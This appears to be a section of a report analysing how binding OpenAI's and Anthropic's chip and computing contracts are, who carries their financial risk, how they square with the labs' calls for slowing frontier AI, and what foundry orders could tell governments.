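In October 2025 OpenAI and Broadcom announced that they would deploy 10 gigawatts of OpenAI's chips by the end of 2029. They had signed a term sheet for the racks, which is usually closer to a statement of intent than to a firm order. Anthropic's agreements are newer, and its prospectus describes many of their terms.

| Agreement | Size | How binding | Delivered by September 2026 |
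|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI with Broadcom | 10 GW by the end of 2029 | term sheet; exit terms not public | first chips |
| Anthropic with Google and Broadcom | 1 GW in 2026 and about 3.5 GW from 2027 | minimum payments to Google; chip leases that end only on default | 1 GW under way |
| Anthropic with SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion of Nvidia-based capacity to 2029 | either side can leave with 90 days' notice from early 2027 | part |

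Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity* takes its figure from a Broadcom securities filing. Citing Broadcom's September earnings call, 22V Research reported that Anthropic would need 5 gigawatts in 2027 and 10 in 2028.

#### OpenAI

Broadcom said on the same call that it had started shipping Jalapeño (Millward, 2026, *Broadcom Q3 Results*). OpenAI's next goal is 100 megawatts, 1% of the 10 gigawatts the two companies announced. Until that first deployment works, the announcement is better evidence of ambition than of commitment.

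OpenAI has no public filing, so outsiders know much less about what it could cancel. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counted OpenAI's signed computing contracts at a face value of $730.4 billion, but found no published cancellation terms for most of them. Some of these contracts may be as firm as Anthropic's. An observer who can't see the terms should use a likelihood ratio between those for an announcement and a firm order.

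#### Anthropic

Anthropic can end its minimum-payment contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). It can also drop parts of the Microsoft deal if Microsoft doesn't deliver them. Sean adds that Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver capacity, so a late data centre also delays payment.

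The SpaceX deal is far less binding than its size suggests. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once it has all the capacity, in December 2026. The non-cancellable periods end in January and March 2027, and with 90 days' notice Anthropic could leave completely by the end of June. It is therefore committed to spending at most about $22 billion from December onwards, less than a fifth of the $120.5 billion. Anthropic seems to be using SpaceX's GPUs to cover its needs until its own long-term capacity arrives.

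Adding up headline figures exaggerates how much a lab has committed. AIStockWire puts Anthropic's contracts at $671.5 billion. It classes $441.7 billion of that as non-cancellable and $218 billion as partly cancellable. Its total is lower than the $900.9 billion in the prospectus, probably because the two count different leases and infrastructure. The October prospectus left out $125 billion to $150 billion of further TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031 because the payments depended on delivery and price.

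#### Who carries the risk

A commitment is weaker evidence of what a lab itself expects if someone else provides the money. Anthropic has agreed to lease TPU systems for five years at a cost of $125.2 billion, and Broadcom will lend it up to $42 billion, about a third of the cost, according to KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. The loans are notes that can convert into Anthropic shares. If Anthropic failed, Broadcom could lose much of the money.

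The loans aren't cheap, however. Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Anthropic can use the notes only to pay rent on the chips, and that Broadcom adds the interest to the debt each quarter. At 9% a year, $1 billion borrowed for rent grows to about $1.56 billion after five years. The rate rises to 13% for notes issued while Anthropic is in breach. A lab that expected its revenue to stall would be reckless to borrow on these terms.

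Outside lenders have taken a smaller part of the risk. According to Epoch AI, investors committed $34.5 billion to finance more than a gigawatt of TPU systems for Anthropic, and Broadcom supports $30 billion of it. The lenders of the other $4.5 billion rely on Anthropic more directly. They must think it will probably pay its rent, but they don't need to expect further breakthroughs, because they earn only interest.

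Broadcom has partnered with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to finance more than 20 gigawatts for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. This would fit within the limit that lithography sets for the industry. By September the partners had closed the financing for Anthropic's first gigawatt, at most 5% of the total. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, has every reason to be optimistic as a seller, and he said the company could "ship significantly more" than it forecast, but he wasn't sure that customers would install the chips on time.

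### The same labs' calls for a slowdown

While placing these orders, the labs' leaders have asked governments to slow frontier development. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. Amodei opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he proposed outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

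Critics think the orders show what the labs really intend. Over 1,000 people signed a statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety in November, accusing Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

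The timing partly supports the critics, because Anthropic kept adding commitments after its September call for a slowdown. Its minimum payment to Google rose from $114.5 billion in the October prospectus to $121.3 billion a week later. Calling for a slowdown also costs far less than signing such a contract. A lab that wanted only to slow its competitors could have made the same call, so by the likelihood test the call is weak evidence of sincerity.

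A defender can reply that no lab can slow the industry alone. If Anthropic cancelled its orders, OpenAI or Google would probably take the wafers, and Anthropic would have less influence over how the technology develops. A company can sincerely want a rule for everyone and still compete until the rule exists. Chips also remain useful during a slowdown, since labs can use them to serve customers and run safety tests.

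Amodei's actual proposal is easier to reconcile with Anthropic's chip orders than critics suggest. Anthropic would owe about $17 billion over a 90-day wait at the first-year rate, but it would keep using the chips because only one kind of research would have to stop. The company would lose some growth but could still pay its suppliers.

A pause of several years would be very different, because Anthropic told investors that it must expand its revenue rapidly to meet its commitments. The exits that Zinner describes depend on failures by Anthropic's suppliers, so a government order to stop training might not release Anthropic from the contracts. They therefore give Anthropic a strong financial reason to oppose a long pause, whatever its leaders think about the risks.

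Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which gives it some room to act against that interest. It has to balance shareholders' returns against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly, as Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains. But this duty doesn't cancel a debt to Google. A lab could make its support for a slowdown more believable by negotiating contracts that let it postpone deliveries if a government restricts training. It would have to give something up to get such a clause, and would have little reason to do so if it expected never to use it.

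### What governments could learn from foundry orders

A government that wants to know how much AI computing is coming could learn a lot from just TSMC and the three HBM makers. A foundry order gives early warning because it comes months, and often longer, before the chips reach a data centre.

The orders translate only roughly into computing capacity. If a government learned that TSMC had orders for 148,000 N3 wafers for AI, it would estimate about 5 gigawatts from the example in the lithography section, or 2.7 from Patel's higher figure for wafers per gigawatt. Officials could narrow the range if they also knew the die size and the yield. TSMC already compares its customers' forecasts with the state of their data centres, so a government might get a better estimate by asking for that analysis than by collecting orders itself.

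Foundries must send quarterly reports to the US Commerce Department, but these leave out the most informative orders, which come from approved designers such as Nvidia, Google and Broadcom. The reports therefore contain little information about the chips that frontier labs use. Extending them to cover approved designers would be a fairly small change, though the companies would want strict confidentiality.

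Foundry orders also reveal little about who will use the chips. Chips from a TPU wafer order may train or run Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude. The user can also change later. Anthropic now rents Nvidia GPUs that SpaceX owns, which nobody could have predicted from the original wafer orders.

Financial filings fill only some of these gaps. In the contracts it published, Anthropic redacted the prices per group of chips, the revenue targets attached to Google's funding, and the amounts of capacity attached to Amazon's. In *Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found 18 business ties, only four of which both sides named. For example, Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to the cloud company Akamai but doesn't name it in the prospectus.

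A government also can't judge capability from the number of chips alone. Better algorithms let a lab do more with the same hardware, and a lab could use a new gigawatt of data-centre capacity to serve an old model to millions of people. Foundry orders would be most useful for estimating the most computing power anyone could use for training, and for noticing when total orders rise or fall sharply.

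### Why a commitment doesn't show that the lab is right

Even perfect knowledge of a lab's expectations would leave open whether AI will keep improving. Suppose labs are right about this 60% of the time, whichever outcome they expect. If a firm order makes an observer 80% sure that a lab expects scaling to continue, the probability that scaling will continue is

$$0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.56$$

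If labs are right about scaling 60% of the time, an order that raises confidence in the lab's belief from 50% to 80% raises confidence in scaling itself only from 50% to 56%. If labs were right 80% of the time, confidence in scaling would rise to 68%. Labs may well be better informed than outsiders, since they can test how unreleased models' performance changes with computing power. But those tests cover only the next generation or two, while Anthropic's obligations run to 2045.

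Similar orders from several companies are weaker evidence than they seem, because labs read much of the same research, and their suppliers and lenders base plans on the labs' forecasts. OpenAI and Anthropic account for about 89% of the $1.57 trillion of contracts that AIStockWire counted. If both are making the same mistake, Broadcom's forecasts and the lenders' decisions will reflect it too.

The network equipment maker Cisco made this kind of mistake during the internet boom. It was struggling to get enough components in 2000, so it committed to large purchases in advance. When its customers cut their spending the next year, it wrote off more than $2 billion of inventory. Cisco's orders had been good evidence of what it expected. Internet traffic kept growing for decades, but not soon enough to use those parts.
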